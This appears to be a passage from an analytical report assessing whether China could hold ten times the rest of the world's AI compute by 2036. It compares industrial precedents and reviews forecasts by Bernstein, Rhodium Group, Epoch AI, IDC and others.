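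These sums are small compared with the cost of a tenfold lead, but they can build factories that produce chips for many years. In the same interview, the podcast's host estimated that about $6 billion of factory investment is enough to produce a gigawatt of American chips every year. At that price, the factories for the 219 quality-adjusted gigawatts of 2036 would cost about $1.3 trillion. China would pay more because its older processes need more machines for the same output, and export controls stop it from buying some machines at all. Still, if the government owned the factories and sold the chips near cost, China could get them for much less than Nvidia's customers pay.

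### Idle data centres

China has already built data centres that few customers want. In 2021 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a plan that encouraged companies to put data centres in the west, near cheap power, and send data there by fibre-optic cable. Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and other regions built many of them, but the connections were too slow for AI services that have to respond in real time. Some of the centres now use as little as 20% of their capacity, according to sources cited by Reuters. A Bernstein analyst expects that by 2028 the supply of China's less powerful chips will also exceed the demand for running finished models.

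Other evidence points to strong demand. Xinhua's *China's power use rises as AI, high-tech industries drive demand* (2026) reports that internet data services used 44% more electricity in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Consumption at the Inner Mongolia hub has grown by about 67% a year for three years, so at least some western centres seem to be filling up. Huawei also says it cannot make enough chips to meet its orders.

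Both can be true, because customers want good chips near cities, and the empty centres often lack good chips and are far from cities. The 20% figure is for the worst cases, not the national average.

A glut would not directly prevent a tenfold lead, because idle chips count towards the compute ratio as long as they work, but it would make the lead harder to pay for. China would have to install nearly as many gigawatts of chips in 2036 as in all the years up to the end of 2033 combined, and customers would need a use for them. But the empty data centres show that Chinese local governments will build ahead of demand, sometimes far ahead, which is how China gained its largest shares of other industries.

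### Industries where China passed 90%

A tenfold lead over the rest of the world means a 91% share of the world total, and China has a larger share than that in several industries. It makes over 95% of the world's solar wafers (the thin slices of silicon in solar cells) and about 98% of its newly produced gallium, a metal used in radar and some chips. It also makes well over 90% of two important battery materials, graphite anodes and lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cathodes.

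Solar comes closest to a precedent for the speed. China made about 1% of the world's solar cells in 2000 and nearly half by 2010. The ratio of its output to everyone else's rose roughly 80-fold in those ten years, close to the 91-fold rise that the AI compute claim requires. But this only brought China to about parity with the rest of the world. Its share of wafers took roughly another decade to pass 95%, and its share of finished panels still seems to be below the 91% needed for a tenfold lead.

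Foreign solar companies lost money as Chinese output drove prices down. Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, became insolvent in 2012, and a South Korean company bought it. SolarWorld, another German producer, also became insolvent in 2017, although Europe and the United States had imposed tariffs on Chinese panels.

Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and China has the world's largest aluminium industry. China's gallium output grew about 20-fold between 2005 and 2015, and prices collapsed. Producers in Kazakhstan, Hungary, Germany and Ukraine stopped production between 2013 and 2019. Expanding gallium output was a much smaller undertaking than making AI chips, since the world uses less than a thousand tonnes of new gallium a year.

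China took over the production of LFP batteries, an American invention. Researchers in Texas developed the material in the 1990s, and the American company A123 Systems built a business on it. A123 went bankrupt in 2012, and a Chinese car-parts maker bought it. Japanese and South Korean companies mostly stayed with nickel-based batteries, so Chinese companies had little competition when demand for the cheaper LFP batteries grew quickly.

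In all these cases, foreign producers left because their customers could buy the same thing more cheaply from China. The effect was similar to that of the construction freeze, but no government had to order it. AI chips could follow this path only if Chinese chips became cheap and good enough for customers outside China to prefer them. But those customers would then have the chips, so China's share of the world's compute would rise much less than its share of chip production.

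China makes more than four-fifths of the world's solar panels but exports so many that it has only about half of the installed capacity, roughly as much as all other countries combined. To have ten times the rest of the world's AI compute, it would have to make nearly all the world's AI chips and keep nearly all of them at home.

### Airliners and leading-edge chips

China has also spent heavily on industries where it is still far behind. In 2008, state-owned COMAC began developing the C919, a rival to the Boeing 737 and Airbus A320, with tens of billions of dollars in state support. The aircraft carried its first paying passengers in 2023. COMAC has delivered only a few dozen since, while Airbus delivers several hundred airliners a year. The C919's engines come from a joint venture of American and French companies, and the US government briefly suspended their export in 2025. Foreign airlines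 are slow to buy the plane because European and American regulators haven't certified it.

Advanced chips have followed a similar course so far. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, and 12 years later SMIC still can't match TSMC's density or yield.

AI chips resemble solar panels in some ways. Several Chinese companies compete to make them, the government pushes customers to buy them, and the home market is very large. Customers mostly care about the cost of computing, so a large number of mediocre chips can do much of the work of fewer good ones. China's cheap electricity makes that easier.

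The technology for producing AI chips is more like that of airliners than that of solar panels. Chinese solar companies bought complete production lines from Germany, Switzerland and the United States, and no government stopped the sales. Chinese chipmakers can't buy EUV machines, and the MATCH Act might cut them off from the best DUV machines and spare parts too. As with an airliner, one missing part can hold up the whole product. Nvidia's software keeps customers loyal, much as certification and trained pilots help Boeing and Airbus.

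The leading AI chips also improve much faster than solar wafers or gallium ever did. A Chinese wafer maker could copy a good process and then focus on cutting costs. A chipmaker that does the same falls further behind each time Nvidia releases a new generation, unless a freeze also stops chips from improving elsewhere.

Flat-panel displays are an intermediate case. They need clean rooms and precise machines, and China went from almost no production around 2000 to making roughly two-thirds of the world's liquid-crystal panels. Samsung stopped making these panels in 2022. China was free to buy the Japanese lithography machines it used, yet after two decades its share was still well short of the 91% that would equal ten times the rest of the world's output.

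## What published projections assume and where they end

None of the projections below show China reaching ten times the AI compute of the rest of the world. The highest projection of computing power, from Bernstein, puts China at a little over three times the American total in 2035 if electricity shortages hold the United States back. Most forecasts that end by 2030 show China far behind.

Most forecasters compare China with the United States alone. This report converts their results by assuming that all other countries together will continue to have a quarter as much compute as the United States, the proportion in Epoch AI's latest estimate. On that assumption, China would have 0.8 times the compute of the rest of the world if it matched the United States, and would need 12.5 times the American total to reach a ratio of ten.

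### Forecasts that end by 2030

In 2025 the AI Futures Project expected China's share of advanced AI chips to stay at about 15% through 2027, or 0.18 times as much as the rest of the world. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and export controls made each unit of compute about 60% more expensive for them. At those rates, China would have been buying about 16% as much new compute as the United States, when it already had 20% as much. The forecast's own inputs therefore implied a slowly falling Chinese share, and Epoch AI's newer estimate of 10% suggests that the share did fall.

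After 2027, the project expects the outcome to depend on how well the controls are enforced. If enforcement stays as mediocre as it was in 2025, China may make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s, and the American lead could shrink to almost nothing by 2030. Strict enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment could delay Chinese self-sufficiency until the late 2030s. The project wants Washington to make enforcement its top priority, so it has a reason to stress how much enforcement matters. Even so, its mediocre-enforcement scenario has China only roughly matching the United States by 2030. If the lead it means is in compute, China would then have about 0.8 times the compute of the rest of the world.

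Blablová and Rahman argued for Epoch AI in July 2025 that China would be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, unless export controls eroded or Beijing solved several technical problems in record time. They did not forecast either side's total compute. Their evidence was mostly about individual chips, and some of it favoured China. Memory bandwidth in Chinese chips had grown by about 24% a year since 2017, compared with 13% elsewhere, and they thought parity could come as soon as the next generation.

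That was optimistic even on their own figures. Nvidia's B200 had 2.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's 910C, and at those growth rates China would need about ten years to close the gap. Nvidia's Rubin now has 5.5 times the bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT. The cautious conclusion has held up better than the trend. Neither author seems to have had a commercial stake in it, but Rahman has since moved to MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, and a halt is easier to defend if China is far behind.

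Epoch AI's later work also projects that China will be behind in 2030. Heffernan says in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* that Epoch AI projects a gap of three to four years between Nvidia's chips and Huawei's, lasting to 2030 or beyond. Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei implies that all Chinese makers together would produce up to about 24 million H100-equivalents that year. If the rest of the world adds 75 gigawatts a year, as in the gigawatt example, that output would be about a fifth of the compute everyone else adds, and less if foreign chips become more efficient.

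*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a forecast by the market-research firm IDC that covers only China. IDC forecast that Chinese AI compute would grow 39% a year, from 1,037 exaFLOPS at the end of 2025 to 2,782 in 2028 (an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaflops). In 16-bit arithmetic, the 2028 figure equals about 2.8 million H100s.

IDC's projection has China's compute nearly tripling in the three years to 2028, but China would still fall further behind the rest of the world. The rest of the world had about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Nvidia alone is making another 23 million in 2026. IDC's 2028 figure for China is about 7% of what the rest of the world will have at the end of 2026. IDC's starting point may be too low. The official total for China at the end of 2025 was about 1,590 exaFLOPS, about 50% higher than IDC's, if both figures use 16-bit arithmetic.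 Raising IDC's 2028 figure by the same proportion would bring China to about 10% of the rest of the world's compute, without counting any chips installed outside China in 2027 or 2028.

RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) expects China to remain "at least a close second" to the United States in AI development. This forecast covers research, talent and applications as well as chips, so it isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, which sounds much worse for China. China has stayed close in AI models with about a tenth of the world's compute, so it could remain a close second in AI even with far less compute than the rest of the world. RAND, which does much of its research for the US government, also expects chip shortages to make Chinese companies choose between using their limited compute to improve their models now and accepting slower progress while they build a supply chain that sanctions can't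 cut.

### Forecasts from electricity and from demand

Estimates of how much compute China could power, or might want, are far higher than estimates of how many chips it can make.

Rhodium Group calculates that China will have enough electricity in 2030 for 280 gigawatts of data centres, mostly from running existing coal plants for more hours. This is more than double the capacity it projects for the United States. Huawei's CloudMatrix needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 system for the same work, so Rhodium treats China's 280 gigawatts as equivalent to about 110 gigawatts of American equipment. It concludes that China will have ample electricity to match American compute.

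If the United States has under 140 gigawatts and other countries have a quarter as much, a Chinese total of 110 gigawatts would be at least 0.6 times the rest of the world's. But Rhodium's American figure is low compared with Patel's series. In the gigawatt example, the rest of the world has 320 gigawatts at the end of 2030, which would make the ratio about 0.3.

Both numbers are ceilings, because they assume that China has enough chips. Rhodium's own estimate of chip production is much lower. It calculates that China's 7-nanometre factories could make enough dies for about 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 if yields are very poor and a quarter of capacity goes to AI, or enough for over 6 million if the yield is 50% and half of capacity goes to AI. Heffernan cites a Center for a New American Security estimate of 26% for SMIC's yield in September 2026, so output may well be closer to the lower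 end.

Six million Ascend 950s would provide as much compute as 3 million H100s, or about 13% of Nvidia's 2026 output. At the efficiency of Huawei's Horinger site, they would draw about 6 gigawatts. By Rhodium Group's figures, China would have enough electricity for dozens of times more AI chips than its factories could add in a good year.

Heffernan argues that energy will decide the contest, but he estimates that at the end of 2026, all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 will take up at most about 10% of China's data centre capacity.

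The steepest forecast comes from *The Evolving Frontier of Future AI Demand*, in the newsletter of the investor itsericding. He expects China to make up more than half of the world's demand for AI compute by the end of the decade, up from 6% in the second quarter of 2025. He also expects American demand for language models to level off as user growth slows, while AI video and self-driving machines become the main sources of growth.

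If supply kept up with this demand, the ratio of China's compute to the rest of the world's would rise from 0.06 to 1 in five and a half years, or by a factor of about 1.65 a year. That is faster than the 1.57 a year needed for the tenfold claim, and at the same pace China would pass ten times the rest of the world in 2035. This is the only forecast here that would reach that ratio if extrapolated.

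However, demand for compute does not guarantee supply. China's share of new capacity has fallen since 2022 even though its companies wanted more chips, and data centres abroad would meet some of the future demand. The premise about American demand also looks weak, given how profitable Patel says Anthropic's compute has been.

### Bernstein's two cases for 2035

Bernstein's projection covers most of the decade and gives China the largest lead in computing power. AllMind's *Can China achieve AI supremacy?*, a summary of press coverage, says Bernstein starts from about 5 zettaFLOPS of AI compute in China and 35 in the United States (a zettaFLOPS is a million petaflops). China matches the United States by 2035 in one case and ends up with more than three times as much compute in the other, where a power shortage constrains the United States.

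The starting figures look reasonable. China's 5 zettaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic equals about 2.5 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million, which includes rented chips. For the United States, Starrs, a lecturer at King's College London, gives 39.7 zettaFLOPS in late 2025, slightly more than Bernstein does. The ratio of the two starting totals also explains the 14% that UDN reported from Bernstein, which now seems to compare stocks of compute.

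The ratio of China's compute to America's would have to grow by a factor of 1.21 a year from the end of 2025 to reach parity by the end of 2035, and by a factor of 1.36 a year for China to have three times as much. Both rates are well below the 1.57 needed for ten times the rest of the world, even though Bernstein's forecast is already favourable to China and AllMind calls the threefold case "aggressive".

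If other countries together have a quarter as much compute as the United States, a China level with the United States has 0.8 times the compute of the rest of the world. In the threefold case, the ratio depends on whether power shortages affect those other countries too. If they do, and those countries still have a quarter as much compute as the United States, the ratio is 2.4. If only the United States falls short, the others keep the compute they would have had anyway, and the same Chinese total gives a ratio of 1.7.

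Reports of the study also give a Chinese total of 1,936 zettaFLOPS in 2035, though it is unclear which of the two cases this belongs to. To reach that total, China would have to increase its compute by 81% a year for ten years. It would then have 55 times what the United States had at the start, but the ratio between the two countries in 2035 would depend heavily on how much US compute had also grown.

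If American compute grew by 49% a year over the same period, the two countries would end up with equal amounts of compute. If it grew by 34% a year, China would have three times as much as the United States. If the rest of the world had stopped building at the end of 2025, China would have 44 times as much as everyone else combined. That ratio would fall to about 18 if the rest of the world stopped at the end of 2026 instead, assuming its stock grows 2.5-fold that year, the rate at which chip sales have been growing.

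The same Chinese build-out could produce parity with the United States or a lead far beyond ten to one. Bernstein did not predict such a lead, because both of its cases assume the United States keeps building.

The Chinese total, equal to almost a billion H100s, is also extremely ambitious. At a growth rate of 81%, China would install about 430 million H100-equivalents in 2035 alone, while its companies are making roughly 1.1 million in 2026. Output would have to nearly double every year for nine years. Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 implies growth at least that fast for the first four years, but it depends on memory factories that China has not built yet. The remaining five years of growth would start from a much larger base.

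**Power and efficiency.** Bernstein expects China to add more than 500 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. China did so in 2025 but was well below that pace in 2026. Bernstein also estimates that Chinese chips are about 25% as efficient as American ones and thinks they could pass 50% by 2035. If efficiency here means computing per unit of electricity, then at 50% China would need twice as much power as the United States to match its compute and six times as much power to have three times its compute.

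By the electricity section's estimate, China could have up to 670 gigawatts of power for AI by the end of 2036 if it keeps building at the 2025 pace. If its chips were half as efficient as American ones, that would equal 335 quality-adjusted gigawatts. In the gigawatt example, the United States would have about 616 by then if it kept four-fifths of the compute outside China. China would therefore match the United States only if the United States built about half as much as the example assumes. Bernstein's first case seems to need a substantial American slowdown too, although only its second case explicitly assumes a power shortage.

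The study also allows for nearly $1 trillion of Chinese investment in AI data centres, but the summaries give no period for this figure. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) puts the 2026 investment of China's main internet companies at about $102 billion, so $1 trillion spread over a decade would mean almost no growth. It seems more likely that the figure is a yearly rate to be reached by 2035, which would require growth of about 29% a year.

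In its baseline projection, Goldman Sachs starts from Wall Street's expectations for Nvidia's data-centre revenue and estimates the investment in buildings, power and equipment that those sales would require. Annual investment rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or 16% a year. If that growth continued to 2035, annual investment would reach about $2.9 trillion, almost three times China's. Nearly all of it would be outside China, because Nvidia now sells very little there.

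Bernstein's parity case is hard to reconcile with these numbers. China would have to get far more compute per dollar than everyone else, though it now gets less. Otherwise, American investment would have to grow much more slowly than in Goldman's baseline, or go to chips that there isn't enough electricity to run. Goldman's baseline may be too high, since it assumes the market's expectations for Nvidia are right and the bank earns fees when companies raise money to build data centres, but only a large error would reconcile it with Bernstein's case.

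American cloud companies are investing about $764 billion in 2026, and their spending is growing by 76%. Chinese companies' spending is growing by somewhat over 80%, according to analyses that Heffernan cites. If both rates somehow continued, China would take about 90 years to match American investment.

Rasgon, Zhu and colleagues (2026) wrote in *人工智能*, a Bernstein report on AI infrastructure published that March, that the United States was clearly adding more compute and that China was "not close". This need not contradict Bernstein's forecast for 2035, but together they imply that Bernstein expects the gap to reverse. Both views can be useful to the investors who buy Bernstein's research. The short-term view supports investing in Nvidia and its suppliers, and the forecast of a Chinese surge powered by new electricity supports investing in companies that build grids and power stations.

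### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group also looks ahead to 2035, using two contrasting scenarios, "Winning" and "Game Over", which it says are not predictions. Neither includes compute figures, so neither can be used to calculate the ratio of China's compute to the rest of the world's.

In "Winning", the United States and its allies pool their markets, protect their networks from Chinese equipment and buy enough from each other to keep their companies growing. They aim to stay ahead in total usable compute and no longer try to freeze Chinese chipmaking at today's level, which Rhodium considers impossible. China has spare electricity but can't sell much AI computing abroad, because its chips use too much power and allied countries don't trust its suppliers.

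The "Game Over" scenario comes closer to a Chinese lead. Under Chinese pressure over rare earths and other materials, Washington relaxes its export controls. American power projects get stuck in permitting disputes, and allied governments build small national systems that cost too much. China's toolmakers take over the domestic market and develop an equivalent of EUV lithography by 2035.

Even this worst case comes too late for a tenfold lead by the end of 2036. China would have about a year to equip factories with the new machines and turn the wafers into working data centres. Relaxing export controls could help China much earlier by letting it buy foreign chips, but factories outside China would then be expanding too. Rhodium expects electricity supply to cap the American and allied build-out in this scenario but not end it.

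China's exports would also make a tenfold lead harder to reach. Rhodium thinks China's home market can't absorb everything its industrial policy produces, so Chinese companies have to sell abroad. In "Game Over", they sell robots, networks and AI services to much of the world. Some of the computing for those services would probably be located in the customers' countries and count towards the rest of the world's total.

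Two of the developments Rhodium is watching resemble the premise that competition stops. If shortages or bad financing ended the investment boom, China might gain time to catch up. If Beijing gained more control over Taiwan's chip exports, it could reduce the supply to everyone else. Rhodium doesn't estimate how either would affect compute. An investment bust would probably slow construction for a few years rather than a decade, and its effect would resemble the earlier case in which the rest of the world builds half as much and China reaches a ratio of 1.5.

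Rhodium sells research and advice on China to companies and investors, and it openly recommends the alliance that wins in its first scenario. "Game Over" is meant to persuade governments to form that alliance. A huge Chinese lead in compute would have made it even more persuasive, but Rhodium describes China winning through networks, devices and cheap AI services.

### Whether Chinese investment takes over after 2035

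In a 2025 online debate about chip policy, one participant claimed that if the decisive phase of AI came after 2035, investment in China would "swamp western production". The participant argued that Beijing can subsidise chipmaking for longer than Western investors will wait for a return, and that an embargo gives it more reason to do so. They also admitted that a command economy can overinvest in the wrong technology and then struggle to change course.

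Another participant answered with forecasts from the trade association SEMI, which expected China to spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025 and the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to spend about $70 billion combined. The reply was that these figures compare China with the whole Western bloc and would be different after another decade of subsidies.

Both points have some merit. By SEMI's figures, China's spending on tools was already 54% of the four others' combined, a far higher ratio than in AI compute. If its spending doubled while theirs stayed flat, it would be slightly ahead. But much of China's equipment goes into factories for older chips, such as those used in cars, which doesn't improve its compute ratio. Rhodium Group estimates that China made 40% of the world's older types of chip in 2025, while TSMC alone had more than 11 times as much advanced capacity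 as SMIC and Huawei.

The other objection was about EUV machines, which the participants who knew the industry best expected China to lack for at least another five years and perhaps well into the 2030s. They pointed out that the Chinese toolmaker SMEE, after 23 years, still had no immersion DUV machine in production. Multi-patterning with older DUV machines probably reaches its limit around the processes the industry calls 2 or 1.4 nanometres. TSMC began mass production at 2 nanometres in 2025, so DUV would take China roughly as far as TSMC had already reached.

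Rhodium's newer data support the optimists about every tool except lithography. Sales by China's five largest toolmakers have grown 36% a year since mid-2024, while the five leading foreign suppliers' Chinese sales have fallen 3% a year. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market. If the whole market followed those trends, Chinese toolmakers would overtake foreign ones there in a little over three years. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, makes nearly every kind of machine a chip factory needs except lithography machines, so the dispute is about how long China will need to make those.

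Timing is a bigger problem for the tenfold claim. TSMC took about five years from announcing its first Arizona factory to producing chips there, although new factories in Taiwan take two or three. Export controls on chipmaking tools also take years to have an effect. Washington and its allies kept EUV machines from China from 2019, and the damage to SMIC was apparent by about 2023. A Chinese investment surge that began in 2035 would therefore increase AI compute around 2038 or later. One participant who works on chip export policy thought that China could catch up significantly in chipmaking after 2035 but was much less likely to do so before then. On that view, Chinese investment could eventually win, but not in time for a tenfold lead by the end of 2036.

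The debate also covered where the chips would go. The participant who expected Chinese investment to win imagined that China made every AI chip and had power at half the Western price. If OpenAI would still pay twice as much for computing as Chinese companies, data centres would tend to go where OpenAI wanted them, probably outside China. Beijing could forbid the exports, but it would lose the best-paying customers. After hearing the replies, the participant accepted that export controls affect who has compute more than they had first allowed.

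### What separates the projections

The table lists the numerical projections by end date. The ratios for the AI Futures Project and the demand forecast follow directly from their shares, and the other ratios are conversions.

| Projection | Runs to | Starting point | Assumption about the rest of the world | Ratio at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2027 | China has 15% of advanced AI chips | Grows as fast as China | 0.18 |
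| IDC, via Tao | 2028 | 1,037 exaFLOPS in China | None | about 0.1 at most |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case for Huawei | 2030 | Chinese memory production in 2026 | Adds 75 GW a year (from the gigawatt example) | about 0.2, for additions |
| Rhodium Group, electricity only | 2030 | Power for 280 GW of data centres | United States has under 140 GW, or 320 GW outside China on Patel's series | 0.3 to over 0.6 |
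| itsericding | 2030 | China has 6% of demand | American demand levels off | over 1, for demand |
| Bernstein, parity case, via AllMind | 2035 | 5 zettaFLOPS against 35 | United States grows more slowly than China | 0.8 |
| Bernstein, power-constrained case, via AllMind | 2035 | 5 zettaFLOPS against 35 | Power shortage holds the United States back | 1.7 to 2.4 or slightly more |

Most of the spread in projections up to 2030 comes from what forecasters count. Those who count chips get ratios of 0.2 or less, while those who count the electricity that could run chips, or the demand for chips, get ratios several times higher.

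Projections for 2035 depend most on what they assume about the rest of the world. The main estimates of China's starting share differ by less than a factor of two. Bernstein expects the relative efficiency of Chinese chips to double, which would double China's compute for a given amount of power. Rhodium's range for Ascend production spans a factor of five. But with a Chinese total of 1,936 zettaFLOPS, changing American growth from 49% a year to zero raises the ratio of Chinese to American compute from 1:1 to 55:1.

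Without further growth in China's favour, these forecasts could produce a tenfold Chinese lead only if everyone outside China stopped building for ten years, and no forecaster here models that. Most of them write for investors deciding where to put their money or for governments that want to stay ahead, and neither audience has much use for such a scenario.
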